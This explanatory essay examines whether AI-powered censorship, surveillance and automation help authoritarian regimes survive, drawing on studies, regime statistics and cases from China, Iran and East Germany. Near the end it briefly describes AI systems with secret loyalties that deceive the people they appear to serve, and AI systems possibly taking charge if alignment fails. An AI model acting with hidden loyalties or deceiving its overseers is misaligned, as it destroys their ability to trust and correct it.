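Censored text changes what software learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia that follows the state's rules, and the other on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two sets associated different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action, and these differences carried over into software built on the embeddings.

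The political scientist Eddie Yang then asked whether this makes AI worse at censorship. In what he calls the "authoritarian data problem," more repression leaves less information in the training data, so the AI performs worse.

### Eddie Yang's experiment on Weibo posts

Yang used about 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score political sensitivity. A working company model is a better guide to real censorship than one that researchers build. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) gives the fullest public account of the experiment and notes that the company remained anonymous.

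The abstract of the 2023 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, reports that the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. In crises, when a ruler most needs censorship to work, the AI's accuracy fell further as people wrote things they had previously kept to themselves.

Yang next tested whether more data would solve the problem. Adding posts from the censored Chinese internet barely improved the model, even in large quantities. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved it significantly, because those users had written the kind of thing people on Weibo avoided. The free internet abroad may therefore help a dictatorship censor its citizens.

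The latest version of *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which Yang presented at a political science conference in 2025, reaches the same conclusions. Neither abstract gives accuracy figures, and the size of the fall in accuracy matters a great deal. A drop from 95 to 93 per cent would mean somewhat more work for human censors, while a drop to 60 per cent could overwhelm them.

Predictions may also get worse during a crisis because it brings new names, places and slogans. These would make a model trained on older posts less accurate even in a country with no censorship. Adding Twitter posts improved predictions, which supports Yang's explanation, since those posts contained what Weibo lacked. But they could have helped partly by supplying more examples of new vocabulary. A comparison with crises in freer countries would help separate the two effects.

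Law doubts that foreign posts can fill the whole gap. Chinese people on Western platforms write differently from those at home, and foreign workers hired to label sensitive posts may not understand the slang. He advises Chinese users abroad to write plainly so that the government can't collect more examples of coded language. If Yang is right, plain posts could also help the government, because open criticism is missing from the domestic data too.

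Yang provides evidence that repression itself makes a model less accurate. Cao and colleagues separately found a gap between automated and human censorship, but such a gap can have many causes. In his dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, Yang concludes that authoritarian politics can also make AI more useful for repression.

### Officials who distort the data

Like citizens, local officials hide information from rulers. They may lose promotions if their superiors hear of unrest, so they have reason to leave protests out of their reports. In 2022 Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that machine learning can't repair data that officials have distorted for political reasons. They were replying to the historian Yuval Harari, who had suggested that AI could turn the concentration of information, a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into an advantage.

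Suppose a province has 100 protests and local officials report only 40. A model trained on those reports learns to associate the conditions before the other 60 with calm. The model may look very accurate if the government tests it against the same reports.

Predictions can also overstate threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that when leaders demand vigilance, officials may exaggerate threats to look loyal. Companies selling the software also have reason to overstate its reliability. Leaders who see a precise-looking risk score may then believe they know more than they do.

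Farrell and his co-authors also expected errors to last longer in dictatorships. If software keeps sending police to one neighbourhood, they will record more offences there, and those records will lead the software to send them again. Journalists, courts or opposition politicians may expose the mistake in a democracy, but criticising the system is dangerous in a dictatorship. Farrell describes the argument in the *Foreign Affairs* article as plausible rather than proven, and says Yang's experiment now provides evidence for a similar one.

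AI can also reduce a ruler's dependence on local officials, because the central government can analyze posts, camera footage and phone records without waiting for local reports. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They found millions that discussed corruption allegations, strikes and protests, and concluded that social media were an effective way to monitor officials. But places with more Weibo use also had more strikes and protests, so allowing this information to circulate carried a risk for the government.

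In *China: Autocracy 2.0* (2024), the economist David Yang, who ran the VPN experiment in Beijing with Chen, argues that the Chinese government has used its bureaucracy and technology to manage information better than older dictatorships could. He also thinks China may go back to relying on technology for control as economic growth slows. If that leads to harsher repression, Eddie Yang's results suggest the data would get worse.

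Autocrats have older ways to find out what people think, including petition systems and opinion polls that only officials can read. These depend on honest answers, which people are less likely to give if they think the government can identify them.

### Models trained on text from around the world

The company's model in Yang's experiment dates from 2023 or earlier. Today's general-purpose language models train on text from around the world, including Chinese written in Taiwan and abroad. Their training data probably includes many posts like the ones Yang had to add from Twitter, so they may avoid part of the problem.

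A censor can also instruct such a model in ordinary language instead of collecting thousands of examples. The leaked Chinese dataset of such instructions contains 133,000 items, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

Eddie Yang wrote in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) that more data, computing power or better algorithms would not be enough to solve the authoritarian data problem. But he also wrote, as he and Roberts had in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), that data from countries without internet censorship could improve censorship. A model trained on worldwide text may already benefit from such data.

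A model won't have equal access to uncensored writing in every language. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and Baidu Baike had over 27 million entries when Yang wrote, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The imbalance can be worse for smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web text available in Uyghur. A model may therefore have seen very little uncensored writing from Uyghurs, one of the groups the Chinese state watches most closely.

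A model that has absorbed propaganda can still be good at recognising dissent. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* uses "censorship bias" for a model's tendency to leave out views that censors routinely remove. The term describes what a model writes, but a censor needs the model only to recognise such views in other people's writing. Most of the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested could correctly classify requests for criticism, even though they often refused to write the criticism. Those requests came from researchers rather than frightened citizens, so they were probably easier to classify than real posts.

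Nobody appears to have repeated Yang's experiment with general-purpose models from 2025 or 2026. The closest published test, *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used older models to try to predict which English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 had been withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. Small models trained on past decisions scored about 93 out of 100. GPT-4o, without such training, scored about 53, ranging from 36 for France to 80 for Turkey. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o was tested on a smaller sample.

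General knowledge of politics was evidently not enough for GPT-4o to work out what each country would censor. But a government can train a model on records of its own past decisions, as Yadav and colleagues did. The study also didn't measure whether accuracy fell as repression rose or during a crisis, so it doesn't test Yang's main claim. Research on Weibo has used even older technology. In *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025), the most successful model was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

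Worldwide text should help most with recognising written forbidden opinions, and it helps much less with predicting who will protest. A model can learn from Taiwanese websites how people criticise the Communist Party, but those websites contain nothing about what a particular factory worker in Henan thinks of his local officials. To find that out, the state needs his private messages, an informant, or a situation in which he feels safe enough to complain.

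## Whether controlled information keeps regimes in power

Most of the dictators forced from power since 1945 were overthrown by members of their own governments. Censors and police spend most of their effort on ordinary citizens, so a state can control what the public reads and still fail to protect its ruler.

### How dictators fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted the authoritarian leaders who lost office by irregular means between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths, elections and planned successions. He could establish what happened in 303 cases.

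| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68 |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10 |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 |

Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not the army took part. The largest group therefore includes Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues in the Soviet leadership replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964. The categories also overlap more than they appear to in the table. Ceauşescu is listed as overthrown by an uprising, but he fell only after the army refused to keep using force against the crowds.

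Coups later became much rarer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and included leaders who left by regular means. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 per cent of those who lost it in the decade to 2012. One likely reason is that there are fewer military governments, where coups are the usual way to change leaders. The share who left during a revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think social media made revolts easier to organise.

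A regime, meaning the group that rules and the rules by which it chooses leaders, often survives when a leader falls. Soviet rule lasted 27 years after Khrushchev lost power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded when whole regimes ended, and found that researchers underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent if they count changes of leader instead.

Regimes have also become more likely to fall to protest. Coups ended about a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 per cent. Of the 44 that fell between 2000 and 2017, protests ended ten and coups about four, according to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (first published in *Foreign Affairs*, 2020). Another 19 lost power through elections, many of them after mass protests. What citizens know and whether they can organise therefore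 matters more to a regime's survival than it used to, though the numbers are small.

### Digital repression and regime duration

The same three political scientists tested whether information control prolongs a regime in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). They gave each country a yearly score that combined experts' ratings of six things a government might do, including filtering the internet, monitoring social media and shutting networks down. Their data cover 2001 to 2017, when 41 regimes collapsed, not counting any that a foreign army overthrew. The average regime had a 3.7 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year.

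Regimes that scored one unit higher on digital repression, slightly more than one standard deviation, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. That would be a large effect if the repression caused it. The chance of surviving 20 years is

(1 − 0.037)²⁰ = 47 per cent at the average risk

(1 − 0.024)²⁰ = 62 per cent at the lower risk.

The evidence that digital repression helped regimes stay in power is weak. The result was not statistically significant when the researchers used two other standard methods. They also found that when the same regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed.

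The estimate also looks too large to be explained by fewer protests. Protests ended 23 per cent of the regimes that fell, so preventing all of those collapses would lower the yearly risk by only 0.23 × 3.7, or about 0.85 percentage points. And when a regime's digital repression score rose by one unit, its chance of facing at least one protest of 50 or more people in a year fell by only 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent.

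Digital repression may also help rulers win elections or weaken rivals inside the government. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, studied 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014 and found that leaders whose governments spread more disinformation online were more likely to stay in office. They argue that disinformation helps a leader justify purges and discourages rivals from organising. But this finding is also a correlation, and it concerns leaders rather than regimes.

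The *Foreign Affairs* article goes further than the working paper, claiming that digital autocracies have become "far more durable" than those without the technology. It points out that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years after that. But coups were becoming less common in the same period, partly for reasons unrelated to the internet. For example, Western governments had begun to suspend aid after coups.

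These figures also describe technology from before 2018. The score covers practices that need no AI, such as shutdowns, and some governments with little technical capacity used them heavily.

### Stable regimes can afford better tools

A government that expects to rule for decades has reason to build an expensive censorship system, and is likely to have the money and loyal officials to run it. Stability would then lead to digital repression (reverse causation), and the two would be correlated even if repression did nothing to keep the regime in power. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for national income and technical capacity, but they could not measure everything that makes a regime secure, such as a disciplined ruling party.

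Because rulers often tighten control when they are in danger, the bias can also make repression look less useful than it is, as it can with police cameras.

Frantz and colleagues give Cambodia as an example of digital repression working. Protests there fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, after the government had briefly blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés and created a "Cyber War Team". But the movement was already fading by July 2014, before the government created the team late that year and gained more power over telecoms companies through a law in late 2015. Those two steps may have kept people from protesting again, but they can't have caused the initial decline. Police had also used force against the protesters.

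Individual regimes don't fit the pattern neatly either. Tunisia's government had the third-highest digital repression score in the study, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. Mozambique's ruling party had one of the lowest scores and stayed in power throughout.

More digital repression was also associated with more torture and political killing. Frantz and colleagues think surveillance helps the police identify whom to arrest, so governments use it alongside violence. In Egypt, the authorities reportedly arrested at least 33 opposition figures after hacking their phones. But a ruler who feels threatened might increase both digital repression and violence, without either causing the other.

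### Mobile internet and trust in government

The effect of censorship on what people think of their rulers is easier to measure, because surveys cover far more people than there are regimes. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) used Gallup interviews with 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, when 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary web browsing and video, was spreading from region to region. The paper compared how opinion changed in regions that got 3G earlier and later.

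In the average region, 3G reached another 39 per cent of the population over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent. Across several measures of approval, the loss was about the same size as the one associated with a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

3G lowered confidence in government only where the government did not censor the internet. In censored countries 3G also brought more people online, but their confidence did not drop. Among countries with an uncensored internet, confidence fell more where the state controlled newspapers and television, presumably because people there had more to learn. In the least corrupt countries, confidence rose.

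Several checks suggest that 3G itself changed people's opinions. Confidence in government did not start falling before 3G arrived. Older phone networks, which handled calls and texts but were poor for browsing, had no such effect. The study also used lightning, which damages equipment and slows network construction, to predict where 3G would arrive late, and got similar results.

The comparison between censored and uncensored countries is less reliable, because governments choose whether to censor. People in censored countries may also hide their views from interviewers, about 80 per cent of whom asked their questions face to face. Fear probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since people with state-controlled newspapers but an open internet did report losing confidence.

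Governments in that position may have the most to gain from AI because they already control television, and cheaper filtering would let them close the remaining gap. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) likewise expect AI to matter most in countries that are becoming more authoritarian, because those governments can now buy systems that took China decades to build.

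A drop in public confidence removes a government only if people can act on it. In 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G mobile internet reduced the governing party's vote share by an average of 4.7 percentage points. A ruler who doesn't hold fair elections can lose that much support and stay in office, as long as people don't revolt and his officials remain loyal.

### East Germany in 1989

East Germany had far more human surveillance than most dictatorships. Its secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 employees by 1989. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite a ratio of one spy for every 66 citizens, while Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one for every 5,090 people. They also cite estimates of between 500,000 and two million informants in East Germany, a country of about 16 million. The higher estimates are doubtful, because the ratio implies only about 240,000 spies.

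Stasi officers tapped telephones, opened letters and joined underground political groups. The state had less control over what people knew, because most East Germans could watch West German television.

None of this stopped tens of thousands of people from marching in Leipzig in October 1989. The security forces did not fire on them. Later that month the party leadership replaced the country's ruler, Erich Honecker, but the protests continued. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and in March 1990 the former ruling party lost a free election.

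In June 1953, East German workers had risen against the same regime. The Stasi was then three years old and much smaller, but Soviet tanks crushed the uprising and the government survived. In 1989 the regime had many more informants, but Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the regime fell because nobody was willing to use force to save it.

AI could have done much of the Stasi's work with fewer people, but the Stasi already had enough staff. A better list of the Leipzig marchers would not have made the police shoot them or the Soviet army intervene. The Stasi may still have helped the regime last 40 years by breaking up opposition groups while they were small, though nobody can say how long the regime would have lasted without the Stasi.

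### China in 2022

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China used health codes to decide who could travel, and a red code could confine people to their homes. In 2022, after a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount.

This was a powerful form of control, and officials did not need to predict who might protest, since anyone who had lost access to their savings had an obvious reason to. But it also showed the public that officials would misuse a health system for political purposes.

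Anger at lockdowns grew through the year. In October, banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing attacked surveillance and called Xi Jinping a dictator. In November, people in several cities gathered with blank sheets of paper in what became known as the White Paper protests. Some openly criticised the central leadership and the political system, although censors were removing posts about the protests and the police had cameras throughout the cities.

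On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of COVID-19 rules since the pandemic began. The protests may have hastened the decision, though economic strain was also a reason to relax the rules. Police then detained or pressured some participants, and censors suppressed discussion of what had happened.

Information control did not keep people off the streets, but it probably made it easier to find some of the protesters afterwards and harder for others to commemorate the protests. The state used much less force than it had at Tiananmen in 1989. It responded mainly by dropping the policy that had angered people, which removed their most immediate reason to protest. Whether information control failed depends on its aim, because the government lost the dispute over policy but stayed in power.

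Carrozza and colleagues report that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records public dissent, has counted more incidents even as digital control has increased. Better recording might explain part of the rise. The rise is also compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces local unrest, because there might have been even more incidents without the technology. Many of the disputes are about unpaid wages or seized land, and deleting posts about them does not resolve them.

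China relies on people as well as software. Neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations watched residents long before the government installed cameras. Much of what looks like the effect of AI in China may therefore depend on people that another government would not have.

### Iran in 2026

Nationwide protests broke out in Iran in September 2022 after 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over how she wore her hijab. The government responded by installing AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it. Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025) reports that a UN investigation condemned the use of apps and online monitoring to enforce such rules.

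Severe economic hardship set off new protests on 28 December 2025, which spread to all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian estimate that millions of people took part, and call these the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The cameras may have discouraged smaller acts of defiance, but they did not prevent these protests.

On 8 January 2026, Iran's government cut off almost all internet access. Security forces then killed thousands of protesters within two days, according to Alhurra, a US-funded Arabic broadcaster. A separate shutdown began on 28 February and overlapped with Israeli and US attacks on Iran.

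Nobody has established how many people died in Iran's January 2026 protests. On 23 January, Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, told the Human Rights Council that there were credible reports of thousands of deaths, according to Iran International. She also cited more than 24,000 reported arrests. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, a figure at the high end of estimates. Novak (2026), in *Six Months After Iran’s January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll*, found that the number was still in dispute in July.

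The scale of the killing is less disputed than the death toll. In March the UN mission said that the repression might amount to crimes against humanity, in a statement reproduced in Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026). By September the mission had concluded that the crackdown did amount to such crimes, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian broadcaster, reported that the mission had found killings in every province.

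Information control is partly why the death toll is uncertain. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, said the blackout had concealed the scale of the crackdown, according to HRANA (2026), an Iranian human rights news agency. The digital rights group Access Now reached a similar conclusion about the government's motive in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026). The blackout also made it harder for protesters to coordinate or warn one another.

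A shutdown also hinders police surveillance, because the police can't monitor messages that people are unable to send. The political scientist Gohdes studied Syria, Iran and internet outages around the world. She found that governments that leave the internet on and monitor it tend to target particular opponents, while shutdowns tend to accompany larger and more indiscriminate violence. Iran fit that pattern in January 2026, when the government shut down the internet during a nationwide uprising. It gave up much of its ability to watch people online and relied on guns. Worldwide, Access Now counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record.

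Six months after the killings, dozens of prisoners linked to the protests were on death row. The government's account, in which its soldiers were martyrs and the protesters included foreign-backed terrorists, had become official doctrine, and nobody inside Iran could challenge it. Iranians had held a funeral for Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, and the regime had survived his death, as autocratic regimes often survive the death of a leader.

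It is hard to tell what kept people from returning to the streets in those months, because the killings had frightened them, the internet was off for much of the time, and the country was under foreign attack. Anastasopoulos and Lian credit violence rather than technology with saving the regime in January. The order of events supports their view, since the protests had already spread nationwide by the time the government cut the internet and began shooting on a large scale.

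### Two ways to read these cases

One reading is that information control failed in both China and Iran. Each government had years to build cameras and filters, and neither could stop a nationwide protest. If the technology was meant to make force and concessions unnecessary, it failed to do so. Iran's rulers killed thousands of people, a strong sign that less violent methods had stopped working.

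However, both regimes are still in power, and censorship doesn't have to prevent every protest to be useful. It may delay protests or keep them smaller, and surveillance helps the police find participants later. On this view, a ruler can tolerate a good deal of information getting past the censors, and even protests like those of 2022, without losing power.

However, a regime's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because regimes usually survive. At a 3.7 per cent yearly risk of falling, about 96 of every 100 autocratic regimes last through any given year, whatever technology they have. The data from 2001 to 2017 cover roughly 1,100 regime-years, about 640 of which included at least one protest. Only ten regimes fell to protest, about one for every 64 regime-years with a protest. Most of these protests were much smaller than Iran's in January 2026, so the danger to Iran's regime was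 far greater than that rate. Still, surviving a protest is not enough to show that AI kept a regime in power.

Other governments have fallen despite strict digital control. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that digital repression rose worldwide between 2021 and 2025, yet young protesters with smartphones forced out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh. Bangladesh had one of the 15 highest digital repression scores in Frantz and colleagues' data. During the 2024 protests, its prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, cut off the internet and security forces killed hundreds of people, but she fled the country within weeks.

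A better test would compare regimes that used different amounts of AI but faced protests of similar size, and would follow them for longer than a few months. Nationwide uprisings are too rare to give a precise answer, and most of the regimes that fell in the existing data did so before AI was widespread. Researchers would also need to know how soldiers and officials behaved. The armed forces obeyed in Iran and stopped obeying in Romania, and none of these studies measures whether surveillance makes soldiers and officials more likely to follow orders.

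## The argument from cheaper control to permanent rule

Cheaper censorship and surveillance would help most rulers, but wouldn't necessarily let them rule forever. The writers who think AI might make permanent rule possible have in mind systems far more capable than any that researchers have measured states using.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that the people who carry out a dictator's orders limit repression, because many of them would refuse orders that are too cruel. A state that used AI instead would escape that limit. He imagines a government that owns a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems that outperform human experts. It could send armed drones to follow every citizen, and it could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. It could also use personal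 AI agents to shape what people believe over months or years.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about how long such control could last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A state could then store its founders' aims in great detail in AI systems that understood them, with enough copies that no local accident would destroy them all. Other AI systems would do all the work needed to keep the state going. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its aims for millions of years. They argue this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

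*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a second paper from the same research organisation, Forethought. It covers how a small group could take power in the first place, even in an established democracy.

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) made an earlier case that depends less on AI. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. When he quoted this estimate on the blog Econlib (2008), he added that readers who feared for their own future were taking him too seriously. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a figure below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

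Together, these works support an argument with five parts. AI replaces the people who enforce a ruler's orders, exposes plots among the elite, and stops forbidden information from reaching the public. No outside rival steps in, and the rulers' aims survive the death of each leader. If any part fails, the regime could end, since generals can still overthrow a ruler who is safe from his citizens.

### How small the yearly risk must be

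If a regime has the same chance, *p*, of losing power every year, it will last 1/*p* years on average, and its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of losing power | Expected rule (years) | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 1.7% | practically zero |
| 3% | 33 | 4.8% | practically zero |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
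| 0.07% | 1,400 | 93% | 50% |

Cutting the yearly chance of losing power from 4 to 3 per cent adds about eight years to the regime's expected rule, which matters a great deal to the people living under it. But the regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, less than a fiftieth of the original 4 per cent, to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

No effect that researchers have measured comes close to making rule permanent. Frantz and colleagues found a difference between regimes in the yearly risk of losing power, from 3.7 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Even if digital repression caused the whole difference, it would lengthen expected rule only from 27 years to 42.

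A fall in protest need not reduce a regime's yearly risk of falling by the same proportion. Suppose facial recognition reduced all protest by a quarter, about the reduction that Beraja and colleagues found in unrest brought on by the weather, and that protests then toppled a quarter fewer regimes. Since protests ended only 23 per cent of the regimes that fell in the same data, the yearly risk would drop from 3.7 to about 3.5 per cent, and expected rule would grow by less than two years. The gain would be larger if facial recognition were especially good at stopping the rare protests that become uprisings. There might also be no gain, because people too frightened to protest can still hate the government without it finding out.

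Permanent rule is more plausible if the yearly risk of a regime falling keeps declining. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime that is not very stable at first could invest enough to survive a few decades and use that time to make itself safer. If the yearly risk began at 4 per cent and halved every ten years, the regime would have about a 44 per cent chance of never falling, and would face most of its danger in the first 20 years. No study has followed AI-using regimes long enough to show whether AI lowers the risk once or keeps lowering it.

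### Replacing the people who carry out orders

East Germany's rulers lost power in 1989 because nobody was willing to use force to save them. Davidson and colleagues say that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, so he has to share some power with them.

Officials can also resist without openly refusing. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants who delay, leak and decline to cooperate are a neglected protection for democracy. They can do this because politicians can't fully observe what officials want or do. This principal-agent problem, which economists treat as a disadvantage for the person giving the orders, benefits everyone else when the orders are abusive.

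During the Second World War, the American intelligence service wrote a sabotage manual for the resistance in German-occupied Europe. *How World War II Bureaucratic Sabotage Endures in the Defense Department* (2024) finds much the same bureaucratic obstruction in the Pentagon today, where it serves no purpose, and recommends AI as one way to reduce it. A government can therefore automate its offices for good reasons and remove a protection against abuse without anyone intending to.

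Suppose an order for an unlawful arrest has to pass through ten officials, each with a 5 per cent chance of blocking it. The order gets through about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If software that never blocks the order replaces seven of them, it gets through about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). This assumes that the officials decide independently. In a crisis they watch one another, so an army may obey for weeks and then stop within hours.

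*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Autocrats have usually had to choose between capable subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal mediocrities, who govern badly. They can use AI to avoid this choice, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

The evidence supports the idea that AI can replace people in desk work. Roberts told Truex that governments used to be limited by how many people they could recruit, train and monitor to do surveillance, and that a machine might ease the principal-agent problem because it has no competing interests. Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying AI. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to remove a warrant check, which eliminated a point at which an official could have refused.

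It is much harder to tell how far governments in general have gone. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that a US government inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot. But this is a count of projects, so a tool that summarises meetings adds as much to the total as one that decides who gets a benefit.

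No study has tested replacing the people who use force with AI. The systems researchers have examined find suspects, read messages and write files, but police officers make the arrests. Iran's government relied on armed men in January 2026. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so someone might seize power after automating only part of an army. Keeping power for centuries would take more, including AI that could do the jobs of people who went on strike.

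A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would still depend on engineers to train the models, install updates and keep the computers running, at least until AI could do that too. The engineers would be few enough to watch closely, but any one of them could do more damage than a disloyal colonel. Davidson and colleagues describe AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve one institution while working for someone else. Such a system could be used against a dictator as easily as against a democracy. In April 2025 they judged that developers could already train models to deceive users, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover.

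A more fundamental doubt is whether anyone can make advanced AI reliably pursue its owner's aims. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how, though they expect a solution to be possible with enough time and effort. If nobody finds one, they think AI systems themselves would likely end up in charge, so failure wouldn't necessarily prevent permanent rule.

### Watching officials and rivals

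Insiders removed most of the leaders in Svolik's count, so a ruler might gain more from spying on his ministers than on the public. Nagawa reports that states are collecting more data on their own officials, and that AI can merge records once kept in separate systems. Leaders can then find and punish large numbers of people they consider disloyal. Gunitsky gives the example of software that detects a change in an official's spending or meetings, without relying on informants who have interests of their own.

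The low base rate that produces so many false alarms in a whole population is less of a problem among senior officials. Suppose five of a country's 1,000 senior officials are plotting, and software correctly classifies 99 per cent of the plotters and 99 per cent of the others. It would flag about 15 people, and a third of them would be plotters. In the earlier example of a million citizens, one in 1,000 of the people flagged was a plotter.

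Still, accusing ten loyal ministers and generals is dangerous, because people who expect to be purged have a reason to act first. Assuming 99 per cent accuracy is also generous, because coups are rare and few plotters leave complete records for software to learn from. Plotters can meet in person, and some may run the system themselves, so they would know exactly what it records and could delete alerts about themselves.

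None of the studies tested whether spying on officials prevents coups. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence, because most dictators fall to coups. The closest study, Yoo and Moon's work on how long leaders stay in office, looked at disinformation rather than surveillance.

Elected governments watch their officials too. According to Democracy Forward, an American advocacy group, IT staff at the US State Department have said that government computers now have monitoring software. The group is concerned about what the administration might do with the records, since it has not said how it will analyse them.

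### Closing the leaks

Researchers have measured how much information gets past censors far more thoroughly than they have measured loyalty. Faster filters and slanted chatbot answers give some support to the claim that AI will reduce these leaks. But a regime evidently doesn't need to stop every leak, since China's Communist Party has stayed in power with a leaky firewall. At least in normal times, the Party needed only for most people not to look for blocked information.

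Amodei expects AI to do more than block information. He thinks personal agents that had learned about their users over years could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any attitude the ruler wanted, so that they accepted a level of repression they would otherwise rebel against. Roberts told Truex that research on targeted messages has so far found no large effects, though a message could still matter if it changed the minds of a few important people. Those studies didn't test an agent that had learned about its user over years in a country where the state also controlled most other sources, and there is almost no evidence either way on whether such an agent could have the effect Amodei describes.

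### Rivals abroad

In extracts on Econlib (2005) from his chapter, Caplan argues that totalitarian states must learn from freer countries or fall dangerously behind, but that contact with those countries demoralises the next generation of totalitarian leaders. He concludes that the great political danger is movement towards a world government, which would have no freer rival for comparison.

Amodei thinks repression could last without a single world government. The world could split into several autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each unable to conquer the others but secure against its own people. He is also unsure whether nuclear weapons would protect the remaining democracies, since AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches.

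They disagree about how foreign countries help people under a dictatorship. If foreign countries matter mainly because they can invade, a stalemate between armed blocs would protect every ruler. If they matter because they show citizens and officials a better life, one free country could weaken a dictatorship without attacking it. East Germany gives Caplan some support, since most people there could watch West German television. But they could watch it for decades before the regime fell, and the lack of Soviet military intervention mattered more when it did.

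Even a small risk from abroad adds up over centuries. Foreign intervention removed 5 per cent of the leaders in Svolik's count. If it accounts for the same share of a regime's 4 per cent yearly risk of losing power, and AI eliminates every other danger, the remaining risk is 0.2 per cent a year. The regime could then expect to rule for 500 years and would have a 14 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. So a regime with capable foreign enemies would probably not be permanent, though most people living under it would die before it ended.

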